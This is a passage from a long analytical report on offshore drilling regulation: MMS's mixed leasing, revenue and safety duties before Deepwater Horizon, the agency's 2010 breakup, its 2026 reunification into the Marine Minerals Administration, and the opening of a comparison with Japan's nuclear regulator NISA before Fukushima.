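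Randall Luthi, who directed MMS from 2007 to 2009 and later moved to the trade association mentioned earlier, denied that the problem was systemic. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel* he pointed out that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf without an accident like Macondo. That is true, but it was also true on 19 April 2010, the day before the blowout, so it doesn't rule out a systemic problem.

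### The scandal of 2008

MMS already had a bad reputation by then, for reasons that had little to do with drilling. In September 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general, Earl Devaney, reported on the Royalty in Kind programme, a unit of about 50 people in the revenue division. It sold oil and gas that companies delivered in place of some cash royalties. According to Carrigan, the investigators made allegations against 19 employees. They alleged that nine had accepted many industry gifts, including parties, trips and event tickets, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. They also alleged that at least one employee of the unit had an undisclosed second job, and that three senior revenue officials had ignored the rules on former employees to find consulting work for two retired colleagues. Most of the alleged conduct in the unit dated from the first half of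 the 2000s.

The people in this unit sold oil and did not approve exploration plans or inspect rigs. After the blowout, many accounts nevertheless confused them with the staff who regulated drilling. Time, for example, called the parties and bribes symptoms of a "deeper rot" of collusion between drillers and those who monitored them.

In a separate case, the inspector general reported in May 2010 that inspectors at the district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted sports tickets, meals and hunting trips, mostly before 2007, from companies whose platforms they inspected. The New Orleans district handled Macondo, and the Commission's chief counsel found no sign that ethical lapses contributed to the blowout.

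Elizabeth Birnbaum directed MMS at the time of the accident and resigned under pressure soon after. According to the Ecological Society of America, she thought the problem might be that regulators lived in the same communities as the people they regulated, and she suggested rotating inspectors regularly. Her explanation fits Lake Charles better than any theory about mandates does.

### The case that the joint mandate did it

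Honigsberg makes this case most plainly, arguing that Watt gave MMS both a huge stream of revenue to protect and the job of regulating the companies that produced it, and that after this the only question was when disaster would come. As evidence of thin oversight, he cites the 60 inspectors responsible for 3,795 production platforms in the Gulf. He also asks why, if combining regulation with revenue collection was efficient, Watt never did the same onshore, where BLM continued to regulate while MMS collected the revenue.

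Bob Graham, the National Commission's co-chair, told reporters that the conflict inside MMS "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010), by a group of legal scholars who favour stronger regulation, also faults the agency for failing to rein in BP. According to Honigsberg, it argues that the structural conflict turned MMS into a "captive agency" that relied on the industry to write its standards and enforced them laxly. The evidence of capture is good, but capture could have had causes other than the joint mandate.

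The argument is hard to apply to the revenue division. Its accountants worked in another state under another associate director, and there is no record of anyone in Lakewood pressing an engineer in New Orleans to approve a well. Any influence would have had to pass through the director's office, by affecting how the director spent time or which budget the director fought for. Honigsberg's onshore comparison is also weaker than it looks, because BLM both sold the onshore leases and inspected the wells, though it did not collect oil royalties. Leasing and inspection were the functions most closely combined in the Gulf office.

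The joint mandate may have made MMS vulnerable, but it cannot by itself explain why oversight got worse. MMS had the mandate from 1982 until 2010, whereas its oversight seems to have fallen behind mainly from the mid-1990s, as drilling moved into deep water. In 1991, nine years after Watt's order, the agency proposed the safety management rule despite having the same conflicting goals.

### The case that politicians and voters did it

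Carrigan argues that MMS gave priority to production in the years before the spill because nearly everyone with authority over the agency did. As evidence, he counts congressional hearings. The table gives the number of hearings at which MMS staff testified, by subject. One hearing can have several subjects, so the rows add up to more than the totals.

| Subject | 1982 to 1995 | 1996 to 2009 |
|---|---|---|
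| Finding oil and gas | 28 | 20 |
| Leasing | 25 | 14 |
| Environment | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation of offshore operations | 22 | 1 |
| Revenue | 24 | 20 |
| All hearings | 77 | 41 |

Offshore regulation came up in 22 hearings in the first period and in one in the second, and that one mostly concerned the Bureau of Land Management's work onshore. In 2010, the year of the blowout, it came up in 13 hearings.

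Each law that Carrigan lists from those Congress passed between 1995 and 2009 mainly encouraged exploration or sought to raise collections. The Deep Water Royalty Relief Act of 1995 waived royalties on new leases in more than 200 metres of water, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. MMS later credited the act with record lease sales in 1997 and 1998. A 2006 law required MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year, most of which had been off limits. According to the *Final Report*, the agency's budget reached its lowest point in 1996, just as deepwater development was starting to grow rapidly.

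Presidents of both parties pushed in the same direction. The Clinton administration encouraged MMS to regulate more cooperatively, and in 2008 President Bush opened all federal waters outside marine sanctuaries to exploration. President Obama announced an expansion of offshore drilling in the spring of 2010 and remarked, less than three weeks before the fire, that modern rigs "generally don't cause spills". Public opinion had also shifted toward energy production. In Gallup polls asking whether energy production or the environment should come first, the environment led by 16 points in 2001, but energy led by seven in March 2010.

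This explains the timing much better than the joint mandate does. It also explains why the safety rule stalled, since the agency that first proposed it had little support in Congress when companies objected. Although the National Commission faulted the combined duties, its view is close to Carrigan's. It wrote that responsibility for the gaps in the rules was "best not assigned to MMS alone" and pointed to the industry, members of Congress and several administrations, which had resisted tighter requirements or failed to pay for them.

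The royalty waiver also does not fit the claim that revenue took priority over safety. Congress gave up royalties to get more drilling, and MMS staff who followed its lead were putting production first, even at some cost to the revenue that critics say had corrupted their judgment. Revenue still mattered, because the waiver helped to sell leases, which companies pay for up front. But if safety staff had to give way to anything in those years, it was more likely to be the leasing programme than royalty collection.

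Carrigan's count has weaknesses too. It leaves out budget hearings, where a committee would be most likely to ask why an agency overseeing ten times as many deepwater wells had hardly any more inspectors. Hearings can also become rarer because a problem seems to have gone away. Offshore operations spilled more than 430,000 barrels in the ten years before 1975 and about 121,000 in the next 35 years, so even members of Congress who wanted safe drilling might have seen no need for hearings.

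The same table also supports the case for separation. Revenue was a subject of 31 per cent of the hearings in the first period and 49 per cent in the second. A director who answers to Congress about money at about half the hearings, and about offshore safety at almost none, will spend the agency's time accordingly. The head of a separate safety agency would at least have had no royalties to testify about, though given the public mood Congress would probably still have ignored that person.

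### Leasing and safety in the Gulf office

The two explanations are more compatible than their proponents suggest. Political demand explains why the pressure for production grew, and the joint mandate helps explain how easily that pressure reached the people who approved wells. When Washington wanted more acreage leased in the Gulf, the instruction went to the regional director, who was also responsible for the inspectors, so he didn't need to overrule a separate safety agency.

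Carrigan's evidence is strongest on revenue. He found that the revenue division was far away and largely separate from safety regulation, but leasing shared a chain of command and some expertise with the safety staff. His point about shared knowledge of the geology is a fair reason to keep leasing and safety close, but it doesn't show which prevailed when they disagreed. To settle that, historians would need to find cases in which Gulf staff asked to delay a well or change a plan, and learn what their managers decided.

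Comparing MMS's Pacific and Gulf operations shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the joint mandate from that of political pressure. The agency had about one inspector for every two facilities off the Pacific coast (10 for 23), but one for every 63 platforms in the Gulf. Both regions had the same Congress, president and joint mandate. But California had opposed new drilling since a large spill off Santa Barbara in 1969, and MMS had not sold a lease there since 1984. Carrigan could argue that the Pacific office was strict because local people wanted it to be, while Honigsberg could argue that the office had nothing left to promote, so the joint mandate had no practical effect there.

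The decision of 16 April 2010 can be explained without either account. The official let BP set its plug at 3,300 feet after a conversation with the company persuaded him that another piece of equipment required that depth. The Commission attributed the approval to poor training and to rules that gave him little guidance on the procedure's risks.

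## The breakup of the Minerals Management Service and its partial reversal in 2026

Twenty-nine days after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar signed Order 3299, which split MMS into three. He did not need Congress, because an earlier secretary, James Watt, had created MMS by order. Congress never wrote the new structure into law, so in July 2026 Doug Burgum, President Trump's interior secretary, was able to reunite leasing and safety by another order. The United States had a separate offshore safety bureau for almost fifteen years. It is hard to say how much safer that bureau made drilling, because new rules and funding arrived at about the same time.

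### From one agency to three

Salazar's staff moved the revenue work quickly. The accountants in Colorado already worked apart from the offshore staff, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR) opened in early October 2010 with the old division largely intact. Carrigan concludes that this part of the reform did little more than rename an existing separation.

Separating leasing from safety took a year longer. Salazar told Congress in the summer of 2010 that the two were so closely connected that splitting them would be "complicated and demanding". In the meantime a temporary bureau, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), did both jobs. BOEM and BSEE replaced it in October 2011.

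Hardly anyone in Congress had asked for a breakup of MMS before the blowout. Members who tried to reform the agency in the 2000s mostly complained that it collected too little in royalties. None of the bills Carrigan found from those years would have broken it up, and one from 2009 would have added the Bureau of Land Management's onshore oil and gas work to it. Of the six bills he counts after the blowout, only one would have kept leasing, safety and revenue in one organisation. The House passed one version of the breakup in July 2010, but it never became law.

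Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS before the National Commission had started work, and the Commission published its report almost eight months after the order, in January 2011. Its advice could have influenced only the last stage, the division of BOEMRE, where Interior did not follow its main recommendation. Some accounts get this sequence wrong, including *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026), which attributes the closure of MMS to reviews by Interior and by the Commission.

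### Two bureaus under one assistant secretary

The final version of Salazar's order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), gave its aim as "independent safety and environmental oversight". BSEE could inspect, investigate, summon witnesses, levy penalties, and suspend or cancel a company's activities. But its director and the director of BOEM both reported to the Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management, whose job included getting the seabed leased.

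Salazar's order left the inspection of offshore wind farms with BOEM, which leased the sites, and let the assistant secretary alone decide when the industry had grown enough to justify a transfer. The transfer came in 2023, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (Schuler, 2026). BOEM therefore both leased wind sites and inspected wind farms for about twelve years. This probably did little harm because the industry was tiny. Even in 2025, inspectors made only about 20 visits to wind facilities.

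The National Commission had wanted a body that would be harder for an assistant secretary to overrule. The table compares its proposal with what Salazar set up and with the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA), which Burgum created in 2026.

| | BSEE, 2011 to 2026 | The Commission's proposal, 2011 | MMA, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Safety and environmental enforcement | Safety | Leasing, safety and environmental enforcement |
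| Legal basis | Secretary's order | Its own statute | Secretary's order |
| Protection for its head | None in the order | Senate confirmation and a term of five or six years | None in the order |
| Money | Appropriations, lease rents and fees | Its own fee income | Appropriations, lease rents and fees |

The table also shows that BSEE had little protection to lose in 2026. An interior secretary could already have replaced its director, shrunk it or abolished it at any time.

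Daily work changed even less than the formal structure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the new arrangement in July 2012, and Carrigan relies heavily on its review. BOEM and BSEE still shared a computer system and a New Orleans office. One senior official told GAO that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues in the other bureau. To keep information flowing, a task force had identified 49 points at which one bureau depended on the other, and the bureaus signed agreements on how to work together.

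Carrigan calls the breakup a symbolic reform, but he argues that such reforms can be useful. A disaster can shift public opinion sharply but briefly, and politicians who respond with lasting programmes may commit the country to a policy that voters will soon stop wanting. A dramatic but mostly symbolic reform satisfies the demand for action and leaves the real choices open until opinion settles. Carrigan has good evidence that opinion did settle. In a Gallup poll a month after the explosion, Americans put the environment ahead of energy production by 16 points, but by March 2011 energy led by nine. Congress held 14 hearings with staff from MMS or its successors in 2010, 12 in 2011 and five in 2012. In December 2010 Salazar took the eastern Gulf and parts of the Atlantic out of consideration for leasing until 2017. Thirteen months later President Obama announced that he would open more than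 75 per cent of the country's potential offshore oil and gas resources.

Two doubts remain about the argument. First, GAO's review came only nine months after BOEM and BSEE separated, and it partly recorded what officials intended to do. Habits, careers and loyalties in a new agency take longer than that to form, so the review cannot show that the split still made no difference in 2020. Second, Carrigan treats the opinion people returned to as their true preference. But people who have not seen a blowout for decades may underestimate the risk of one. If so, the public was better informed when it was alarmed in May 2010 than after it had calmed down in 2011.

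### New rules and new money

Interior changed the drilling rules while the offshore agency still had a joint mandate. In May 2010 the department suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the suspension as too broad, and Salazar replaced it with another that had much the same effect. He lifted it in October 2010, but companies had to meet the new requirements before they could drill. Interior approved no deepwater permit until the end of February 2011.

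Some of those requirements began as a notice that MMS sent to companies in June 2010, which required chief executives to certify their operations and also required independent checks. The same court struck the notice down because MMS had issued it without public comment. By then BOEMRE had put much of its content into the Drilling Safety Rule, which took effect on 14 October 2010. The rule strengthened the requirements for preparing and maintaining wells and for testing blowout preventers, and it required professional engineers and independent experts to check well designs. A second notice in June 2010 required every exploration plan to estimate how much oil could escape in the worst case and explain how the company would respond.

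A day after the Drilling Safety Rule, BOEMRE published the Workplace Safety Rule, the safety management requirement that MMS had first proposed in 1991. The deadline for companies to put their programmes in place was November 2011, one month after BSEE opened, so comparing offshore safety before and after the split mixes the effects of the split with those of the rule.

In 2013 BSEE added rules that gave any worker on a rig the authority to stop dangerous work and required independent audits of safety programmes. Its 2016 well control rule included a requirement that blowout preventers on the seabed have two shear rams, much as consultants had recommended to MMS. BSEE loosened parts of that rule in 2019, under the first Trump administration, and tightened some of them again in 2023. A separate safety bureau could evidently write strict rules, but it also relaxed them when the president wanted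 more production.

Within three weeks of the explosion, the Obama administration also asked for $29 million in emergency funds, which Congress approved. In September 2010 the administration asked for $91 million more for the following year, $25 million of it from inspection fees. The remaining $66 million would have raised the agency's original budget request by 36 per cent. The September request covered both stronger safety work and the reorganisation, so it is hard to separate the spending on each.

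Companies also made changes that did not depend on which part of Interior housed the inspectors. ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell formed a joint venture to build equipment that could cap and contain a deepwater blowout. Noble Energy received the first deepwater permit after the suspension partly because it could use a similar system from another group. In 2011 the American Petroleum Institute set up a Center for Offshore Safety, which helped companies with the new safety programmes.

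### What the separate safety bureau achieved

The record of large spills does not show whether the split made drilling safer. American waters had one blowout on the scale of Macondo between 1975 and 2010 and have had none since. If the true rate were one blowout every 36 years and had not changed, the chance of having none in BSEE's roughly 15 years would still be about 66 per cent. If the reforms had halved the risk, the chance would be about 81 per cent. The lack of another blowout is therefore weak evidence that safety improved.

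Smaller losses of well control are frequent enough to count, but their number might fall only because companies drilled less, as they did during the suspension. Even a fall in the rate per well could be due to the new rules and better equipment rather than the separate bureau.

Inspection figures have a different weakness. Offshore inspectors made about 11,980 visits to oil and gas structures in 2025, or roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 structures Interior oversaw. In 2009 the Gulf alone had almost 4,000 facilities and about 60 inspectors. The inspectors' workload has probably become lighter, but at least partly because there are far fewer structures to visit. The number of visits also doesn't show what the inspectors checked.

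GAO's audits are the most useful evidence because they examined how the bureau worked. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) concluded that a restructuring BSEE began in October 2013 had not fixed long-standing weaknesses. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2016), the bureau still handled incidents using procedures that predated the blowout. It also had no criteria for deciding when to take enforcement action, although, as GAO pointed out, investigators of the disaster had recommended a review of how the agency used its penalties. Inspectors who found violations in 2016 therefore had little more guidance than inspectors had under MMS.

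A year later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) criticised BSEE's leaders for starting several programmes to improve the bureau since 2013 and finishing none of them. GAO's representative, Mr Rusco, thought that federal oversight had made much progress since 2010 but gave more of the credit to staff in the regional offices than to their superiors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. Petroleum News reported that the superiors had made little effort to consult those experienced staff about the new programmes. The bureau also faced falling revenue and inspection fees too low to cover its needs. The House Oversight Committee's *Examining GAO Findings on Deficiencies* (2017) announced a hearing on the bureau's leadership and the Obama administration's reorganisation.

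These failures concerned money, management and skill, and had little to do with leasing, which BSEE no longer handled. One of them also fits the theory of agencies with several tasks. BSEE's leaders committed in their 2012 plan to finding ways to measure the bureau's performance. They tried three times to develop them, first with a contractor in July 2014, but in 2017 they still had not put any into use. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, the reason to separate safety from leasing is that safety is hard to measure. Separation keeps safety work from competing with easily measured tasks, but it does not make that work easier to measure.

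The most direct evidence that the split did some good comes from Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years and was acting director of BOEM early in the current Trump administration. He told Northey and Stevenson that once BSEE existed, its head automatically attended the regular meetings between political appointees and bureau heads. Before that, offshore safety had mostly come up only after an accident. He called this "a significant change in the visibility of the safety program". Reformers hope for this effect because a safety official who regularly attends such meetings can object before a decision is final. This is one man's recollection, however, and he added that a merged agency could keep safety just as prominent if its managers wanted to.

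A case in Alaska shows the limits on what a separate bureau's officials could say in public. In the autumn of 2025, when BSEE was still separate, its top official there wrote in a public comment that staff cuts had left his office "below sustainable levels" for the leasing already under way, while a new law required more lease sales. The administration put him on leave after reporters picked up the comment. The protections the Commission proposed might have made such a remark less risky, though they covered the director and would not automatically have extended to a regional official.

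### Interior's case for reunification

Ryan Zinke, Trump's first interior secretary, had considered merging the bureaus in 2017. Interior announced on 3 April 2026 that it would merge them, and Burgum signed Order 3451 on 10 July. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* contains the fullest version of Burgum's case for the merger.

Burgum argues that the split rested on a wrong diagnosis because, he writes, reviews of the disaster found that its root causes were mainly "operational failures by companies and operators", rather than faults in the organisation of MMS. The National Commission did trace the immediate causes to BP, Transocean and Halliburton, but it also concluded that combining leasing and safety had weakened MMS, which Burgum does not mention. Safety regulation exists because companies make dangerous mistakes, so their failures here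 do not settle whether MMS was well placed to catch them.

He also argues that the two bureaus duplicated executives, administrators, computer systems and support staff for a common mission, and spent effort coordinating with each other. The merger is easier, he adds, because their staff already share locations in New Orleans, California, Alaska and the Washington area. In its *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Department of the Interior expects to drop the agreements between the bureaus and run a single review of companies' plans and permits. It also claims that safety would benefit because one bureau would follow a project from the lease to the removal of the platform, and that this matters more as companies drill into hotter and higher-pressure rock.

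Carrigan uses this argument from shared knowledge to defend keeping related tasks together, and it has some merit. But MMS handled both the lease sale and the later approvals at Macondo, and still did not adequately examine the well's risks at either stage.

If staff in the two bureaus were already walking down the hall to talk to each other, as Carrigan's finding on daily work suggests, merging the bureaus will not bring them much closer. The merger will still save some paperwork, and Interior can reasonably argue that the split added paperwork without adding much independence. That argument applies to the split as Salazar carried it out, but not to the stronger version the Commission proposed.

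Burgum also argues that the lessons of 2010 are now in regulations, which the merger does not alter. He writes that the reforms to well control, safety management programmes, blowout preventers, inspection capacity and independent verification all "remain in full force". The Department of the Interior's *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration* promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks". Burgum's statement leaves out the 2019 changes to the well control rule, and the department's promise covers the transition, not what the merged agency may do later. The 2027 budget request lists "reducing regulatory burdens" among the new agency's aims, although this partly means that companies will deal with one organisation instead of two. Regulations also depend on the people who enforce them, and MMS neglected its own shear-ram rule at Macondo.

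Burgum accepts the reformers' reasoning on revenue. His order leaves ONRR under a different assistant secretary to avoid "any future potential conflicts of interest". But he describes the conflict between leasing and inspection only as "perceived", although the leasing staff had much more contact with drilling safety than the revenue staff did. If a conflict of interest justifies keeping the revenue staff separate, it is hard to see why a similar one between leasing and inspection should count for less.

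The administration's wider aims explain the timing better than any of these arguments. Burgum writes that the merger will help the administration pursue "energy dominance" and the mining of critical minerals, the metals that industry and the military need. A 2025 law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet. The new agency will also lease the seabed for mining, though no company has mined it commercially in American federal waters.

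Industry representatives welcomed the merger but did not claim to have asked for it. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, said in a statement to Rigzone (*DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*) that two agencies administering the same law can produce "inconsistencies and delays". James Noe, a lawyer who lobbies for the association, told Northey and Stevenson that companies had seen the original split as unnecessary but not objectionable. He attributed the merger to the government's wish to handle seabed mining efficiently, not to oil companies. Rick de la Torre, whose firm lobbies for a seabed mining company, said his industry wanted "clearer lines of authority".

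### The case against it

The critics think leasing will dominate the merged agency. "The push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm," said Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official who helped direct the response to the spill. She also rejected efficiency as the standard, arguing that safety rules for dangerous industries are supposed to slow things down and that the country has to decide whether it wants that friction. Andrew Hartsig of the Ocean Conservancy, an environmental group, worried that enforcement would "take a backseat" in the agency's culture.

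Kayyem's point about friction is the stronger one because it responds directly to Interior's argument. Two bureaus that disagree have to argue it out, perhaps before an assistant secretary, whereas a single bureau can settle the matter out of sight. Interior sees the time spent on such disputes as waste, while Kayyem sees it as protection. Both can be right about different disputes, since arguing over which bureau's form a company fills in doesn't make anyone safer.

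Other critics emphasize the old scandals. Miyoko Sakashita of the Center for Biological Diversity told AP that the government broke up MMS because its regulators were "too cozy" with the industry. That is an objection to regulatory capture, which can also happen in a separate bureau. The worst of the scandals also involved the revenue staff, who remain separate.

More than a week after the announcement, several senators did not seem to have heard of the plan, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Stevenson, 2026). Democrats who knew of it disliked it, and several Republicans approved of the streamlining. Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds Interior, accused Burgum of breaking the law by not notifying Congress in advance.

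On 8 July 2026, two days before Burgum signed the order, Senators Martin Heinrich and Alex Padilla and Representatives Jared Huffman and Luz Rivas, all Democrats, asked GAO to investigate. They wrote that the merger raised concerns about "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety. They also pointed to staff losses and the new mining duties, and noted that about 95 per cent of offshore production now comes from deep water. The release announcing the letter, EIN Presswire's *Ranking Members Heinrich and Huffman Lead Call for Investigation*, describes the safety oversight as something "Congress established", but the letter correctly credits Interior. The difference matters because only Congress could have removed a firewall that it had established.

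GAO confirmed that it had the Democrats' request to investigate the reorganization and was still deciding whether and when to take it up, according to a Politico report reproduced by Jared Huffman's office (*Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). In the same report, the National Commission's lead investigator called the merger "exceedingly reckless". Burgum signed the order without waiting for GAO's answer.

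### The new agency's budget and first months

Interior's 2027 budget request would shrink the combined agency as it forms. The 2026 column below shows what the two bureaus would have received under the new headings.

| Activity | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 request ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas leasing, permits and inspections | 234.9 | 186.2 | −21% |
| Environmental programmes and enforcement | 78.7 | 52.5 | −33% |
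| Seabed minerals | 13.8 | 17.8 | +29% |
| Executive direction | 37.5 | 30.2 | −20% |
| Renewable energy | 20.0 | 0 | −100% |
| Removal of abandoned platforms | 2.9 | 0 | −100% |
| Oil spill research | 15.1 | 9.5 | −37% |
| Total | 403.0 | 296.2 | −27% |

Press reports put the cut at 42 per cent because they counted only the money Congress would provide after deducting rents and fees from companies. On either measure, the cut seems inconsistent with the request's own text, which mentions "budgetary increases" for workforce, safety and permitting. Seabed minerals is the only budget heading that would grow.

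The table also allows a rough test of the duplication argument. The savings from having one leadership instead of two should be easiest to see in executive direction, which accounts for about $7 million of the $107 million cut. Some duplicated support work may sit under other headings, but most of the reduction comes from the agency's programmes. Interior would cut full-time posts, which numbered 1,304 in 2025, from 1,096 to 874.

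In 2026 BSEE had its own budget, with $156.8 million for operations, safety and regulation. The budget request puts nearly all of that money under one heading with leasing. This lets the merged agency move money between goals, as a joint agency can in Carrigan's model. The head of the MMA will have more freedom to do so than any offshore official has had since 2011.

Payments from companies would cover a larger share of the remaining budget. Rent on leases would provide 30 per cent of the agency's money in 2027, up from 20 per cent in 2026, and inspection fees would rise from 9 to 13 per cent. Rents grow with the number of leases, but the Congressional Research Service's *Offshore Energy Agency Appropriations, FY2026* explains that Congress subtracts such income from what it appropriates. An extra lease therefore makes the agency cheaper for Congress to fund rather than simply adding to its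 spending, which is a milder form of the incentive that critics saw in MMS. BOEM and BSEE also drew on lease rents, so the split had never removed this incentive.

Congress may not accept the request. A House bill for 2027 did not mention the merger and would cut BOEM by 20 per cent and BSEE by 11 per cent. At a hearing in May, Burgum addressed the staff cuts by pointing to the centralising of communications, computing and personnel staff in his own office. He said the aim was to have more people in "the jobs that actually matter" and that he wanted "more inspectors". The request's spending summary does not commit the agency to a specific number of inspectors.

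Order 3451 leaves open the most important question, whether a safety official in the Gulf will be able to stop a well without the consent of someone who is also responsible for leasing. The agency's director has nine months, until April 2027, to settle its structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for enforcement. The director must also expand and modernise inspections and report on them to the secretary by July 2027. In April people familiar with the plans expected Matthew Giacona, then head of BOEM, to run the agency, but by the autumn Mike Olsen was its acting director, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Sets Date for First Seabed Mining Lease Auction*.

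The agency has moved faster on leasing. In November 2026 it held its first sale of seabed mining rights, near a protected atoll off American Samoa, as The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026) reported. American Samoa's governor had opposed commercial mining there as premature, and environmental groups had gone to court. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) lists a second proposed sale, off the Northern Mariana Islands, for 16 December. Lease sales have dates and prices, so they are the most visible work of an agency that both leases and inspects, and its inspectors may have done good work in the same months without attracting attention.

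## Japan's nuclear regulator inside the industry ministry before Fukushima

Unlike MMS, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) did not sell leases or collect royalties. The minister above it, who ran the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), held the joint mandate to promote and regulate the industry. NISA's history therefore bears on a narrower question than that of MMS, about inspectors whose only task is safety but whose superiors, colleagues and next posts belong to a ministry that promotes the industry.

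### How reactor safety came under METI

METI's two roles came from reforms meant to improve safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* begins with a 1957 law that let the prime minister license reactors. In practice, the Science and Technology Agency had much of the influence, and it also served the commission that steered nuclear development. Under that system the government licensed Fukushima Daiichi, whose six units were built between 1967 and 1978.

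In 1978, after a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship Mutsu, Japan's parliament, the Diet, created the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) to give independent advice. The same package of laws moved the licensing of commercial reactors to the minister in charge of METI's predecessor, which was already responsible for developing nuclear power. The ministry had therefore held both roles for more than 30 years when the tsunami struck.

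The next reform followed a September 1999 accident that killed two workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura. The Science and Technology Agency had misjudged the plant's hazards when licensing it, and its inspectors had later missed breaches of the licence. In January 2001 the government gave the regulation of fuel plants to the new NISA, along with power reactors, explosives, high-pressure gas and mines. About 90 of NISA's first 260 staff came from the Science and Technology Agency. NISA was attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, the part of METI that planned the country's energy supply, so much of the safety work had moved from one body that both promoted and regulated nuclear technology to another.

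The NSC was supposed to check NISA's review of each licence application and catch anything NISA had missed. After the Tokaimura accident, the government moved the commission to the Cabinet Office and raised its staff from 20 to 92, but it could still only advise the minister. Han, Chin and colleagues point out in *Post-Fukushima Reforms within the Japanese Nuclear Power Sector* that this left NISA dominant.

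The second check was also weak because both bodies were likely to miss a danger that the NSC's guides left out. NISA's reviewers usually relied on guides that the NSC had written for its own reviews, according to *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* (Morimoto and Sawada, 2021), a commentary that first appeared in Japanese in 2011.

### Careers and expertise

NISA had six heads between January 2001 and August 2011. Morimoto and Sawada compare this with five-year terms for American commissioners, six-year terms in France, an average tenure of seven years for heads of the Swedish regulator, and a Finnish director who could stay until age 67. NISA's second head, Kazuo Matsunaga, held the post for 15 months and by 2010 was METI's most senior civil servant. Regulating reactors was one step in a career at a ministry whose main purpose was industrial growth. No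 rule barred NISA's staff from returning to the offices that promoted nuclear power.

Some officials later took jobs at power companies, a practice known in Japan as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". Han and colleagues think that the hope of such a job may have discouraged senior NISA officials from pressing for reform. The best-known case at the time, however, involved a promoter of nuclear power rather than a regulator. Toru Ishida, a former head of the energy agency, became an adviser to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, about two months before the accident. The Washington Times (2011) counted 26 people among regulators and their advisory panels who had ties to the industry or to groups that promoted nuclear power. Such ties are weak evidence about any one decision, because most people who understand reactors, in any country, have worked with those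 who build or run them.

Dependence on the companies' knowledge probably mattered more than the jobs. NISA's staff had little specialist training, so the government drew on university professors for its committees. After TEPCO admitted falsifying safety records, the government created a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which carried out part of the inspections from 2003.

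The style of regulation also required little independent judgment. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) describes "homework style" regulation, in which the authority sets tasks and treats a plant as safe once the company has completed them. It contrasts this with rules that set a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and leave the method to the company. The homework style works only if the regulator sets the right tasks, but NISA had no regular schedule for revising its old requirements and no formal way for its own experts to challenge them, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had both.

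### Loss of power and severe accidents

A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, and cooling usually needs electricity. Japan's 1977 guide for reactor design required plants to survive a total loss of alternating current, called a station blackout, for about 30 minutes. The United States adopted a stricter requirement in 1988, and its plants became able to withstand a blackout of at least four hours.

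Japanese officials discussed following the American example in the early 1990s, but the NSC kept the old standard, arguing that Japan's grid and backup generators were very reliable. It let the companies decide whether to prepare for longer blackouts, such as the one that later lasted for days at Fukushima Daiichi. The Diet's inquiry found that the commission's working group had asked the power companies to help write the reasons for not changing the rule.

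Measures against severe accidents, in which the fuel melts, took a similar course. In 1992 the NSC recommended that companies prepare for them, and METI's predecessor asked them to do so voluntarily. The companies did so over the next ten years, but planned mainly for equipment failures inside the plant and hardly at all for earthquakes or floods.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered plants to prepare to cool their fuel even if an explosion or fire had destroyed a large part of the site. NISA officials learned of the order on visits to the United States in 2006 and 2008 but did not pass it on to Japanese companies. By 2010, NISA was considering mandatory severe accident rules. The companies worried that new rules would force them to modify running reactors and would help residents who were suing to close the reactors. Severe accident measures became a legal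 requirement only in 2012, according to Katsuta and Suzuki in *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*.

### The tsunami estimates of 2008 and 2009

The ground around the four reactors that later failed was 10 metres above sea level. From 2002 TEPCO assumed that no tsunami at the site would exceed 5.7 metres. In July 2002, a government panel of earthquake scientists warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded.

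In 2006, NISA and the companies studied what flooding would do to a reactor, and TEPCO's results indicated that water above the level of the site could cut off all power. The same year, the NSC tightened its earthquake guide, and NISA told companies to check their existing plants against it, including for tsunamis.

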